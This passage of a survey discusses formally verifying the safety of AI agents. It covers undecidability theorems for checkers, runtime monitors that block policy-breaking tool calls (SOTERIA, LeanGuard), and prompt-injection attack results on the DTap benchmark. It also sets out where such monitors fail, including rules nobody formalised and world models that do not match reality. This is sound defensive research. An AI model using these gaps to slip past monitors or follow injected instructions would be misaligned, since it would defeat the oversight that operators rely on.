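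This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem requires, among other conditions, that Φ turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that puts every new version behind the same output filter never does this, so the theorem does not apply to it. Similarly, a program whose nth version prints the number n and halts never stops changing, but a one-line induction proves that no version prints a word.

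An agent that writes its own tools raises this problem in practice. The old certificate still covers a new tool that only combines existing ones, because running it just carries out a sequence of actions already checked. If the new tool can do something that no sequence of existing actions could, the library has changed and needs a new check.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI powerful enough to supervise a general AI would itself need supervision, and so on without end. Certificates can end this regress where they exist, because the program that checks a certificate can be much simpler than the planner that produced it.

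### Checkers that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, defined a system as "safe" if it never makes a false claim. A system could meet this definition and still do harm, so the terms in the later version are clearer. There, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use three definitions:

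- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct, though it may also say "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every task for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always halts, and a program G runs A to check whether G always halts. If A outputs "yes", G runs forever; otherwise G halts. An accurate A cannot output "yes", because that would make G run forever. So G always halts, and anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning, even though A can never confirm it.

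The theorem also covers planning tasks in which the states are the configurations of a program, the moves are its steps, and the goal is a halted configuration. For every accurate, trusted and deterministic system, there is such a task where the system answers "don't know", although a short proof shows that the goal is unreachable.

The result on graph reachability shows that a similar limit applies to finite problems. For every number T, the proof constructs a program that runs the checker to find out whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If the checker returns "no", the program halts at once; otherwise it runs forever. An early "no" would therefore be false, so an accurate checker must abstain or run for almost T steps. The program's possible states form a graph of size T, so to answer, the checker needs about as long as walking through the whole graph. A human who trusts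 the checker can settle the question with a proof whose length does not depend on T.

A sound library checker is accurate in this sense. If the library can simulate any machine, it can simulate the checker too, so the theorem applies to the checker, although the checker fails only by declining to answer.

The hard cases are also unusual, since each must contain a description of its own checker. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate system could still solve many interesting tasks. They add that once AI systems are general-purpose, programs might plausibly call the system that checks them. A new checker could settle the old hard case by assuming that the old checker is accurate, but the same construction then produces a hard case for the new checker.

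### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems from components with proven properties and ensuring that every system halts. A neural network without loops always halts, and if its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs. Adding a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one takes less computation. An agent may still call the network in an endless loop, so they suggest a step counter that forces it to stop, or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward for continuing.

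Even if every program is guaranteed to halt, safety can be undecidable unless the size of the inputs is also limited. Suppose a program runs a machine T for as many steps as its input has symbols, and prints a forbidden word if T has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it is safe only if T never halts, so no algorithm can decide safety for all programs of this kind. Epistemic planning has a similar problem, because each product update finishes but a plan can contain any number of updates.

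Real computers have finite memory, so every question about their behaviour is decidable in principle. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M states, a number with 301,030 digits when M is one million (125 kilobytes). Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for something like 2^80 states instead, but listing them at a billion per second would still take 38 million years. Harrison and colleagues noted in 1976 that limiting the number of new objects likewise makes the leak question decidable but not easy. A usable check on such systems has to cover many states at once, as an invariant does.

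### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot provide strong assurance, because testers may miss serious failures. They propose equipping AI systems with three components: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In a library check, the library and the update rule serve as the world model, and the forbidden goal as the specification. The undecidability theorems mean that no verifier can handle every rich world model. Developers can still choose a simpler model or accept a weaker guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

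In November 2026, two research groups published formal checks for language-model agents. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of tool calls that branches depending on their results. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible run obeys the policy.

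In their example, an airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking and only after a check that the passenger has not flown yet. An agent plans to look up the booking, compute its age and cancel the reservation if it is no more than 24 hours old. The verifier rejects the plan because it omits the check that the passenger has not flown, and the agent has to repair it.

Verifying one plan is easier than verifying a whole library of tools. The airline's library is unsafe because its tools let an agent cancel without checking for flights. The proof covers only the agent's chosen plan, and the agent may deviate from it, so a monitor also checks each tool call and blocks any that would break the policy. If a call is blocked, the plan helps the agent find another way to finish the task.

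He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks. With their method, all runs conformed to the formal policy, compared with at most 93% for the other methods, and the agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best of those methods. The perfect conformance does not depend on the proofs, because the monitor blocks violations even when Dafny cannot verify a plan after a fixed number of attempts and the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one. Planning ahead helps the agents complete more tasks.

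In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use a monitor without a verified plan. They write the policy in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A rule can refer to the current state and to past events, such as whether the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. If the evidence is missing, the monitor denies the call. A computer-checked proof shows that the monitor's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy.

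Five Qwen language models attempted τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with and without a monitor that blocks calls forbidden by a formal policy. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the monitor and none with it. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% without the monitor to 68.9% when it only blocked calls. When the monitor also reported which rule a call had broken, the share was 70.9%, which is not a significant change from 72.7%.

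The monitor interfered with legitimate tasks much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that use malicious instructions to mislead agents. In this test, it allowed agents to read certain data but not to change any. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The completion rate stayed the same in the telecom tasks, which required no changes to data.

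A monitor also cannot enforce rules that nobody has formalised. The Lean policy contains only the written rules that a program can check when an agent calls a tool. A language model judged the τ²-bench runs against the full written policy and flagged violations in 9.7% of the runs without the monitor and 5.6% of the runs with it. Sankar and colleagues treat these figures as approximate because the judge can make mistakes.

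Translating a written policy into formal rules can also introduce errors. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that rules extracted by a language model are not safe to enforce mechanically. Their structural defects fall into a few recurring types, which a simple program can detect by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions. Finding one further defect, in how a rule behaved, required records of past conversations. For both SOTERIA and LeanGuard, people reviewed the formal rules by hand.

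The example rules in both systems concern facts, amounts and earlier calls, so a monitor can check them against stored data. A rule such as "the customer must not find out that another customer has complained" would need an epistemic model, because the customer may learn something even from a refusal.

### The model and the world

LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if the monitor's data match the real environment and every call with consequences passes through the monitor. A proof about an action library similarly depends on each action doing what the model describes and on the agent having no other way to act. A checker cannot establish either condition by reasoning within the model.

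Suppose a developer tests an agent in what is meant to be a simulation, but a configuration error has connected some of its tools to real systems. The forbidden goal is "the agent affects a real system". If every action in the modelled library affects only simulated systems, a correct checker certifies the library as safe. The proof is valid for that library, but the agent's actual actions differ from the modelled ones.

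SOTERIA's monitor can catch some modelling errors while the agent is running. After each tool call, it compares the result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they do not match, because proofs that relied on the postcondition can no longer be trusted. This works only if the result reveals the error, and by then the action has already had its effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. Each action in the misconfigured test would then have a second version, whose marked event affects a real system. The checker would find a violation after one action. Someone would have to inspect the actual test set-up to rule the violation out.
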